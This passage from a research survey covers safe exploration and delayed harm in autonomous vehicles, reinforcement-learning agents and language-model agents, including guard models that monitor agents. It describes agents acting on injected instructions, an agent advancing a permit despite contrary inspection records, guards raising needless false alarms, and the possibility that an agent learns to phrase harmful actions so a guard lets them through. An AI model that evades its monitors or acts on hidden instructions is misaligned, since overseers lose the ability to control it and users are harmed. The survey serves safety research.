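The collisions that were the pedestrian's fault reflect a general problem with the method. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find failures the car could not have avoided and to repeat one kind of failure. Both problems arise because the reward counts any collision as a success and favours the most likely one. If the car brakes reliably, the most likely collision may well be a pedestrian walking into it.

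In the test, two cars approached a crossing while a pedestrian set out from each side. It counted as a failure if a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. The search found all 25 failures requested, but in every one the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

Their remedy was to reward the tester for failures that differ from those it has already found. They divide the path of each run into the same number of segments and measure the average distance between matching segments. A new failure earns more the larger its average distance from the earlier ones. With the same number of search rounds, the results changed as follows:

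| Kind of failure | Basic reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Both searches found 25 failures, but the search with the new reward uncovered two faults in the cars that the basic one had missed. Most of the failures were still of the old kind, partly because the measure compares paths rather than causes. It rates a pedestrian walking into a stopped car from the left as very different from one walking into it from the right.

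To exclude unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formal rules for assigning blame for an accident. A collision counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the run, and the penalty for other runs depended on that share instead of the distance. In a test with one pedestrian, the basic reward led mostly to collisions in which the car had done nothing wrong. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors made the car drive into a pedestrian who had stepped in front of it.

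The rules cover only how the car responds once a collision is imminent. If it drives too fast past a row of parked cars and then brakes as hard as it can when a child runs out, its response is proper under the rules, so the collision doesn't count. A tester that uses this reward therefore tends to miss the early mistakes that make a later failure unavoidable.

### Does guidance beat random testing?

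In the aircraft study, guided search found 18 encounters with a near collision, while unguided search found none. Other comparisons are less one-sided, and several measure different things.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest results, but its method requires a complete model of the environment. For every action in every state, the method calculates the highest probability of staying safe that the agent can still achieve afterwards. This is the same quantity as the security cap for dead-ends. A state's importance is the difference between the values of its best and worst actions. At the junction, the long path has a value of 1 and the short path 0, so the importance is 1. Inside the corridor, every action has a value of 0, so the importance is 0. Ranking states by importance therefore directs the tester to the choice that caused the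 catastrophe, however long the delay.

The tester checks what the agent would do in the most important states, removes from the model the actions the agent wouldn't take, and recalculates two estimates of safety. The optimistic estimate assumes that the agent takes the safest action in every state not yet checked, and the pessimistic one assumes that it takes the most dangerous. If the pessimistic estimate for a state meets the safety target, the agent is certain to meet it from that state, provided that the model is accurate.

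In a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, 33 decisions were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Without the ranking, the same procedure had to check almost every state. Random test runs of ten steps found only a few of the unsafe states and could not prove that any state was safe.

A second task shows how a count of failures can mislead. A simulated drone had to avoid buildings in gusty wind with a probability of at least 95%. At the second-highest wind setting, the full analysis found 15 states, out of about 25,500, in which the agent was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible. Random testing produced an average of 613 failed runs there. Most of these probably came from states where no agent could have met the target, from repeated starts, or from bad luck that the 95% target allows. At the highest setting, there were 775 avoidably unsafe states and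 1,120 failed runs. The random runs lasted at most three steps, so they could not have revealed a later crash.

Without a model, guidance can fail to help. MDPFuzz (Pang et al., 2022) slightly changes starting conditions it has already tested. It keeps a changed version if the agent earns less reward from it, or if the resulting sequence of states looks unlike earlier ones. In the original study, MDPFuzz found more failures in 12-hour tests than a version without the second criterion, but the study did not compare it with random testing.

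Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the original MDPFuzz code. In one task, the program stored the final state of each run instead of its starting condition. In another, about 20% of the attempted changes to the starting condition left it the same. They rewrote the method, extended the comparison from four tasks to seven, added random testing and tried different settings. In most cases, the simpler version found more failures than the full one, and they concluded that looking for unfamiliar sequences does not lead to more failures. Judging unfamiliarity also becomes harder as runs get longer. The method calculates about two probability densities per step, and its original developers told Mazouni and Gotlieb that their statistical models were too weak for long sequences. The original code updated one of these models using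 only the first state of each run.

Keeping changes that lower the reward also has a limit. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) note in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful run of Cart-Pole earns the same reward, so a tester can't use the reward to tell a run that almost failed from an easy one. In their method, a designer uses common sense about the task to name the conditions that should be hardest, such as a high initial speed, and the tester tries those first. It then spreads its tests evenly by choosing values far from those already tried. If it has tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, it next tests 1 and then 0.5.

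Lin and colleagues report that this takes less than half as much testing as random testing to find a first failure. For an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, like the humanoid described earlier, halving the testing would still leave 55,000 episodes. They also report that the tests are more diverse than random ones, but diverse tests don't necessarily produce diverse failures. Like the failure predictor, the method varies only the starting conditions, so it doesn't help find failures caused by sudden events during a run.

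## Experimenting when the harm arrives after a random delay

In many experiments outside a simulator, the harm arrives after an unpredictable delay, and until then nobody can tell whether it is coming, whereas a tester knows by the end of a stress test whether the system failed. The economists Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, work out how far a planner should take such experiments. One of their examples is the Greenland ice sheet, where past warming may already have triggered catastrophic melting.

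### The stock, the threshold and the legacy

The planner controls a stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Raising the stock brings benefits now, but there is a threshold somewhere above its current level, and the planner has only a probability distribution for where. When the stock first passes the threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that can't be cancelled and that arrives after a random delay. The planner can observe only the arrival. A lower stock at that time can reduce the damage.

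Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on ice that gets thinner with distance from the shore. The first crack, which the skater can't hear in the model, represents the trigger. The damage depends on how far the skater is from shore when the ice breaks.

Only raising the stock to a new record level counts as an experiment, because a return to an old level can't trigger anything new. The "legacy" of past experiments is the probability that they have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has arrived so far. It falls while nothing happens and rises with each new experiment. If two planners have the same stock, the one who reached that level more recently and quickly therefore faces a higher legacy.

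The delay follows an exponential distribution, so a pending catastrophe is equally likely to arrive at the next moment no matter how long it has been pending. Liski and Salanié chose this distribution because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

### How much a quiet period proves

Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe, which arrives after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 20 steps. Of 1,000 such experiments, 100 trigger a catastrophe. The chance that a delay lasts longer than 10 steps is exp(−10/20), or 61%, so after 10 steps 39 of the catastrophes have arrived and 61 are still pending. Of the 961 experiments that still look harmless, 6.3% will therefore end in catastrophe. After 60 steps, about 5 catastrophes are still pending among the 905 experiments that look harmless, or 0.55%.

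With several experiments, Bayes' rule gives

w = Σ pₖ exp(−aₖ/d) / [p₀ + Σ pₖ exp(−aₖ/d)]

where w is the legacy, pₖ is the initial probability that experiment k triggers the catastrophe, aₖ is the number of steps since that experiment, d is the average delay, and p₀ is the probability that no experiment triggers it. This is a step-by-step version of Liski and Salanié's formula, which treats time as continuous.

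Now suppose an agent runs five experiments, each with a 10% chance of triggering a catastrophe if the earlier ones have not. The table compares running them on consecutive steps with running them 60 steps apart.

| | Consecutive steps | 60 steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that one of the five triggers a catastrophe | 41% | 41% |
| Legacy one quiet step after the fifth experiment | 37% | 10% |
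| Further quiet steps until the legacy is below 5% | 49 | 16 |
| Chance that the fifth experiment caused a catastrophe that arrives 20 steps after it | 18% | 94% |

The agent gathers little evidence in the fast series because all the experiments are recent. When it starts the fifth, it has watched the first for only four steps, and 82% of delays last longer than that. With long gaps, it has watched the earlier experiments long enough to almost rule out harm from them, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the latest one.

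The fast series also makes the cause hard to find. If a catastrophe arrives after the fifth experiment, the chance that a particular experiment caused it ranges from 18% for the fifth to 22% for the first. With an exponential delay, these chances are the same whether the catastrophe arrives one step later or a hundred. Knowing the cause matters if other agents are to learn from the accident, for example through a shared table of catastrophic actions, but not in the economic model, where a catastrophe ends the planner's problem.

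Spacing the experiments gives the agent better information about its current situation, which is useful only if the agent can act on it. Spacing doesn't make any of the experiments safer, as the 41% in both columns shows.

An agent might label each experiment harmless after a fixed number of steps without a catastrophe. With a limit of 10 steps, 6.3% of these labels would be wrong. The right limit depends on the delay, which the agent may not know. If the average delay is equally likely to be 20 or 200 steps, the chance that a catastrophe is still pending after 60 steps without one is 4.2%, almost eight times as high as when the agent knows that the average is 20. If every catastrophe took at least 100 steps to arrive, 60 steps without one would be no evidence that the experiment was harmless.

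### When to hold back and when to resume

The best policy depends on two different reasons for caution. If no catastrophe is pending, a higher stock could trigger one. If one is already pending, there is nothing left to trigger, but a higher stock could make the damage worse. Liski and Salanié show that a planner who raises the stock and then stops for good should weigh the two concerns by the legacy:

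g(x) = [(1 − w) h(x) L(x) + w L′(x)] / (1 + rd)

Here g(x) is the net benefit of raising the stock slightly above x and holding it there, and h(x) is the chance per unit of stock that the threshold lies just above x, given that it isn't lower. L(x) is the loss if the catastrophe arrives at stock x, and L′(x) is the extra loss from one more unit of stock. The divisor discounts the loss for the delay at rate r.

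This equation gives stock level E at w = 0 and level D at w = 1. A planner should never stop for good below E, while D is the target for a planner who knows that a catastrophe is coming. The two standard approaches in earlier economic models correspond to these extremes. One assumes that a catastrophe is always pending (w = 1). The other assumes that it strikes as soon as the stock crosses the threshold, so a planner who has seen no catastrophe knows that none is pending (w = 0).

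If E is below D, cutting back does little to limit the damage. A planner who starts below E never lowers the stock, and stops raising it somewhere between the two levels. The higher the legacy at that point, the higher the final stock, because the planner wants to collect the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their pandemic example, E is 50 infections and D is 110. In their model of a carbon budget, a planner whose initial legacy is above a critical value keeps emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

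If D is below E, retreat is worthwhile, and a high legacy leads to more caution. In a second pandemic example, the planner starts at 230 infections and imposes a complete lockdown. As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy falls and the planner gradually lifts the restrictions. Infections return to 230, but the planner does not experiment beyond that level because it is already above E. When the previous record is below E, the planner may also retreat at first, but later passes the old record and continues to E, so experimentation stops and then resumes. This holds as long as the best path stays below both the level the planner would choose without any catastrophe and the highest possible threshold.

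The carbon model gives a rule for when to retreat. Suppose the stock is above E, one more unit of emissions is worth 1 now, and each unit of stock adds 4 to the damage. With an average delay of 20 steps and a discount rate of 1% per step, the extra damage is worth 4/1.2, or 3.3, today. The planner should cut back if the legacy times 3.3 is more than 1, so the legacy must be above 30%. The planner therefore retreats after five experiments in a row, which leave a legacy of 37%, but holds the stock where it is after the spaced series, which leaves 10%.

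Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, find a similar pattern in a race to develop an innovation, where results arrive with a lag. Investors alternate between periods of declining investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear if the lag is short enough. Unlike experimenters facing delayed harm, these investors are waiting for good news, and they also face competitors.

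Liski and Salanié suggest that legacy beliefs could explain why Sweden's response to Covid-19 was more relaxed than Finland's or Norway's. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that nobody could contain the virus, and Liski and Salanié interpret this as a belief in a high legacy. The example illustrates their model but does not test it, because they did not measure anyone's beliefs and because a high legacy in the model can justify either a relaxed or a strict policy, depending on whether E or D is higher.

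The model also has more structure than most learning agents can rely on. All experiments lie along a single scale, so if one level is safe, every lower level is too. A robot that has tried one action safely may have learned nothing about whether another is safe. The planner also starts with a correct distribution for the delay, and a lower stock never postpones a pending catastrophe.

### An agent that must try everything

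Liski and Salanié's planner may stop experimenting for good without learning whether a higher stock would have been safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that isn't allowed to stop like this. An "asymptotically optimal" agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation, in every environment that a computer program could describe. How it reached that situation doesn't matter, so an agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal.

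The result rests on the following assumptions:

- The environment never restarts.
- The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.
- In the real environment, no course of action leads to almost maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

Under these assumptions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible once there are no more recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would cause it with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit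 a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan it has repeated opportunities to carry out. Suppose it carries out one such plan three times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the fourth attempt, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second, it keeps accepting rewards that stay below the maximum when it could get the maximum forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. The same argument rules out any other finite number of attempts.

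If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent's chance of surviving approaches zero as it keeps repeating the plan. The plan can end with a long wait, so the result also covers delayed catastrophes. The result doesn't establish how soon the agent will be destroyed.

A weaker version of the standard, which requires the agent to do well only on average over time, leads to almost the same result. Cohen and colleagues identify three existing agents that meet one of the two standards, and all three explore enough to be destroyed or incapacitated.

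One objection is that the standard is unreasonably demanding, because it requires success even in environments where an action that has failed a thousand times brings endless reward on the next attempt. An agent that considers such environments very unlikely can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that the switch will never happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should start by trying the uncertain action, which raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. But if the action still gives nothing at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent gives up. It may then miss the better reward forever, much as an agent with an overcautious safety critic never discovers the critic's error.

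This behavior seems sensible, but its safety depends on how accurate the agent's initial beliefs are. An agent that wrongly believes a fatal action is promising will try it.

### Asking instead of trying

Without outside knowledge, no algorithm can solve the problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with two actions each. In one, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot safely find out.

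Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in each state. The agent acts on its own only if the adviser might have chosen the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it lets the adviser choose. The agent's average loss compared with the best policy approaches zero as it plans further ahead, but the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

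Cohen and colleagues use a weaker standard than optimality. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They tested it in a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and scored higher than both the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee is safe only when exploring, and could still destroy itself by following a plan that it wrongly rates as good.

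Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this weakness with an agent that plans for the worst case among the explanations of the world it finds most plausible. The agent also learns to match the mentor. If the designer makes it pessimistic enough, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it to avoid that event. However, the calculation it requires is generally too large for any real computer.

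Later work replaces this calculation with a measure of similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. Even with this assumption, in some problems an agent must either keep asking for help or face almost certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

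*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophes to earning rewards, with no resets and infinitely many states. Learning may be extremely slow, since the paper's bound on the average loss per step shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

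These methods have an advantage when harm is delayed, because the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without waiting for the harm. In the 2024 model, the agent never observes the risk and learns only from the mentor's choices. But the mentor has to know which actions are safe. If the mentor considers an action safe because it hasn't caused harm yet, the agent learns the same mistake.

### What a reset changes

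The destruction result doesn't apply to a simulator that someone can reset. An agent there can try every plan, fall into every trap and start again. Resets also solve the attribution problem. A tester can give each of the five experiments its own copy of the simulator and run each copy for 60 steps, so a catastrophe in one copy can't have been caused by an experiment in another.

The simulator must include the harm, however, and Kosoy warns that a simulation may not reflect everything that matters in the physical world. The runs must also last long enough for the harm to arrive. With an average delay of 20 steps, runs that stop 50 steps after the fatal action miss 8% of the catastrophes they trigger, and runs that stop after 10 steps miss 61%. If every run ends at a fixed time, actions near the end will look safer than the same actions at the beginning.

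## Language-model agents: harm that appears many actions later

Tests of language-model agents can also miss failures if runs stop too early. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that read files, send emails or update records. One task can take dozens of calls, and harm may appear long after the step that led to it.

### What changes with text and tools

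In the earlier examples, a state was a square on a grid or the position of a robot's joints. For a language-model agent, the state is the history of the task, including the user's messages, the agent's text, and every tool call with its result. The agent almost never sees the same history twice, so a risk estimate has to generalise from similar ones. This is difficult when an action's safety depends on one sentence near the beginning of the history.

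A step can also be harmless alone but harmful in combination with earlier steps. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a computer to calculate the lighting for a video game, which requires a particular version of the graphics driver. The agent later prepares the same computer for training a model and plans to install a newer driver. Updating a driver is routine, but here it would break the lighting setup.

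The harm also can't always be detected with a simple signal, as a robot's fall can. In an example from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but the original records show that the fire-safety inspection has to be repeated. The agent reads those records, reports no discrepancy that would block the permit, and moves it to its final stage. The update looks routine to anyone who hasn't seen the records. Jia and colleagues therefore have another language model read the whole run and judge whether it was safe, in addition to using a program that counts calls to forbidden tools. Any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the measured failure rate.

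### How often agents fail, and how late

Jia and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated scenarios in 16 risk categories. A simulated user spent up to four turns pressing the agent to go ahead. On average, the judge rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe.

The rate exceeded 60% in several categories where the failure develops during the task. These categories include "long-horizon instability", where agents become unreliable during long tasks, and "objective drift", where an agent gradually moves away from its original task. But these runs have at most four turns, with no more than one tool call in each, so they are too short to reveal harm that takes dozens of actions to appear.

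*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 37 actions between when an agent first read altered information and when it first acted unsafely.

### When the rule is far back in the conversation

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is trying to mislead it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents still follow a safety rule that the user stated much earlier. In one case, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. A long, harmless conversation about other subjects follows. The user then asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, with or without repeating the backup rule. A program checks whether the agent made the backup before deleting the file.

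There were 103 such cases, and each model ran every version five times. The long conversations had 56 to 160 messages. Shen and colleagues count a "GHOST" failure only if the agent completes the task safely when the user repeats the rule and unsafely when the user doesn't. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of all runs in which the agent completed the task unsafely.

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated | GHOST failures |
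|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 |

A long conversation or an unrepeated rule alone had little effect on GPT-5.5's unsafe rate, but together they raised it to 12.4%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception because it often broke the rule even when the user had just repeated it.

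In this experiment, the long delay is between the user stating a rule and the agent breaking it. The deletion does its damage at once, but until then the agent can still make the backup, so it has not entered a dead-end and a check just before the deletion is enough. Shen and colleagues built a guard that stores each safety rule when the user states it, adds it to later requests where it applies, and checks the agent's actions against it before they take effect. With this guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in the tests, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. The test cases suit the guard well because every rule requires one action before another, which a program can easily check. The guard would not stop the driver update, which breaks no rule the user has stated.

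### How a small chance adds up

Shen and colleagues also prove a result about agents that keep working for a long time. They define the hazard as the probability that the agent breaks a rule at its next opportunity, given everything that has happened so far and no violation yet. If the hazard is at least ε at every opportunity, the agent gets through n of them safely with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Therefore

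P(violation within n opportunities) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500. The steps don't have to be independent, because the 1% chance applies after every possible safe history. But only steps at which the agent could break the rule count. If the rule concerns deletion, an agent that reads 100 files and deletes one has had only one opportunity to break it.

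If the opportunities never end and the lower limits on the hazard add up to infinity, a violation is certain to happen eventually. A hazard that is always above zero does not guarantee this, because it can shrink too quickly. If it halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 and 1/8, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. Shen and colleagues give this example to show that violation is not inevitable for every agent. If the hazard instead falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of staying safe for n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero.

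The measured rate of 11.5% is an average over different cases, so it can't simply be used as ε. Its 95% confidence interval, from 6.4% to 17.1%, is about twice as wide as it would be if all 515 pairs of runs were independent, which suggests that the same cases tended to fail repeatedly. This makes a large difference to the total risk. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule in 1% of tasks and never in the others. The chance of at least one violation is 63% over 100 tasks picked at random, but only 1% if one randomly picked task is repeated 100 times.

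### Training a guard to forecast harm

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate guard model, Vanguard, to stop an agent before a delayed harm becomes obvious. Vanguard checks each action the agent proposes and can end the run before the action takes effect. It does the job of a safety critic, but instead of producing a number, it writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next and then labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

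The training data come from simulation. Language models write a task and a set of tools, one model acts as the agent, and another generates the tools' replies, so no real files or accounts are at risk. The danger may come from a user with a harmful aim, from instructions hidden in a document, or from the agent's own mistakes. The researchers split each run at important decisions, and GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each split and summarised the part after it. Of the resulting 75,180 examples, 45% were safe, 30% potentially unsafe and 25% unsafe. Like the balanced batches in intrinsic fear, this mixture could make the guard too suspicious, because ordinary work probably contains far less danger.

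For each partial run, the model writes eight forecasts, and for each forecast it gives eight verdicts. A verdict earns 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format. The reward for a forecast is

½ × similarity to the real continuation + ½ × average reward of its eight verdicts

Suppose one forecast has a similarity of 0.8, but only two of its eight verdicts are correct. If all eight have the correct format, their average reward is 0.325, and the forecast earns 0.56. A forecast with a similarity of 0.6 but six correct verdicts earns 0.69. Training makes a forecast more likely if it scores above the average of the forecasts for the same partial run. The model therefore learns to predict the events that matter for safety, even if it gets other details wrong.

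Like the failure predictor trained on weaker agents, the guard learns directly from how recorded runs continued. The method has no fixed risk horizon, but the forecast must fit in a few sentences.

### How well the forecasts worked

Xiong and colleagues tested the guard on four benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. AgentDojo places malicious instructions in data the agent reads, Agent-SafetyBench covers risky tool use, and AgentLAB contains attacks that unfold over many turns. LPS-Bench has long computer tasks in which a plan may have harmful consequences later. The table shows the percentage of test runs with an unsafe outcome. Vanguard was trained from Qwen3-8B, so the second column shows how the same model performs as a guard without the new training.

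| Benchmark | No guard | Qwen3-8B | Best of six other defences | Vanguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 16.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 29.3 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| AgentLAB | 28.8 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 8.8 |
| LPS-Bench | 84.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 7.5 |

The paper's headline improvement of 15.9 percentage points is relative to the average of six other defences, one of which made almost no difference on two of the benchmarks. Compared with Qwen3-8B, the average unsafe rate fell by 8.9 points, from 16.0% to 7.1%. Most of this drop came from LPS-Bench, the benchmark designed for delayed consequences.

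The forecast itself seems to help. On the three benchmarks other than Agent-SafetyBench, Vanguard's average unsafe rate was 7.2%. It rose to 12.3% when the trained guard gave its verdict without writing a forecast. It fell to 5.2% when the guard was given a summary of what actually happened next, which no guard could have in practice.

To test how early the guard can detect danger, Xiong and colleagues showed it only the first part of each run. On LPS-Bench, the unsafe rate was 49.8% when the guard saw the first quarter, 27.9% with half, 15.1% with three quarters and 7.5% with the whole run. Another guard did better with only the first quarter, at 33.2%. Much of the protection on long tasks therefore depends on evidence from later in the run. Because the cutoffs are fractions of a run, they don't show how many actions before the harm the guard stepped in.

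There is less evidence on false alarms. The agent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks both with Vanguard and without a guard, so the guard caused no net loss there. The other three benchmarks have no such figure. A guard that stopped almost every run on LPS-Bench would also have a very low unsafe rate, so the results don't rule out that Vanguard was too cautious there. A version that gave the verdicts three quarters of the weight in the forecast's reward had an average unsafe rate of only 3.4%, but with it the agent completed just 46.4% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

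The guard may also miss harm that depends on something much earlier in the history, because the training settings limit the partial run to 6,000 characters. The conversations in the GHOST tests had at least 6,000 tokens. Tokens are pieces of words that average about four characters in English, so at most about a quarter of such a conversation would fit.

### When an alarm comes too early

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guard should not raise the alarm as soon as harm is conceivable, because harmless work often starts with the same steps. In its example, an alarm at the first sight of personal data would block a report that the agent is authorised to produce. Likewise, at the junction, a guard that stops every agent at the gate prevents all the catastrophes but also every trip along the long path.

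They therefore mark three points in each harmful run. The signal is the first step at which the danger is visible, the boundary is the step that breaks the policy, and the last preventable step is the latest at which stopping still prevents the harm. Their guard, StepSafe, can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it, and its reward depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
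|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or in a harmless run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The guard also learns from its own false alarms. When it repeatedly stops similar harmless actions, it writes a rule that explains why they are safe. Training uses the rule only if it marks as safe at least half of a sample of those actions and none of the known violations used to test it.

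Gu and colleagues tested the idea on 327 pairs of recorded runs, each pairing a harmful run with a harmless run of the same task. StepSafe classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs and flagged both as harmful in 16.5%. Qwen3-4B, the model StepSafe was built from, classified both correctly in 36.4% and flagged both in 55.0%. These results support the claim that a guard can learn to separate harmful work from similar harmless work. Comparing pairs is also fairer than counting early alarms, because an early alarm in a harmful run still prevents the harm and is a fault only if the guard would also raise it in harmless runs.

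On five benchmarks with 4,033 recorded runs, this version of StepSafe failed to intervene by the last step at which the harm could be prevented in 27.6% of the harmful runs, and it raised false alarms in 20.0% of the harmless ones. SafePred, an earlier guard that predicts the consequences of an action, did worse on both counts, at 36.1% and 34.8%. But the two guards differ in size and training, so the result doesn't show that forecasting itself caused SafePred's higher error rates. Gu and colleagues did not test Vanguard.

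Even StepSafe's false alarms would be a burden in ordinary use. If 1% of 10,000 runs were harmful, then at these rates the guard would stop about 72 of the 100 harmful runs in time and interrupt 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. There might be fewer false alarms in practice, because harmless runs in a safety benchmark probably look more suspicious than everyday work.

In practice, the two approaches are closer than they seem. Vanguard ends a run only when its label is "unsafe" and lets the agent continue when the label is "potentially unsafe". StepSafe can ask a question at that stage, which is less disruptive than stopping the run and may resolve the uncertainty. They disagree more about harm that gives no early sign. Gu and colleagues assume that the signal comes no later than the last step at which the harm can be prevented. If an agent enters a dead end that still looks harmless, the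 danger becomes visible only when it is too late, and their schedule would reward the guard for letting the agent go in. A forecast could help, but only if the training data contain similar dead ends.

### Which of these studies steer exploration

Jia et al. and Shen et al. measure how often agents fail. Xiong et al. and Gu et al. train guards to predict or stop harm. Both guards learn by reinforcement learning, but they try different forecasts and verdicts on recorded runs, and the agent they monitor doesn't learn.

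Chen and colleagues run a failure search, in which feedback from earlier tests guides later ones. Gu and colleagues do something similar on a smaller scale by creating new training cases for the kinds of violation their guard gets wrong. None of the five studies has a learning agent that uses a risk estimate to decide which actions to try.

A guard could screen an agent's actions during training, as safety critics do for robots. Its mistakes would then matter more than they do in a benchmark. A language-model agent rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to phrase a harmful action so that the guard lets it through, just as the agent in Road Runner exploited a gap in the Blocker. False alarms could also go uncorrected, as they do with an overcautious safety critic.
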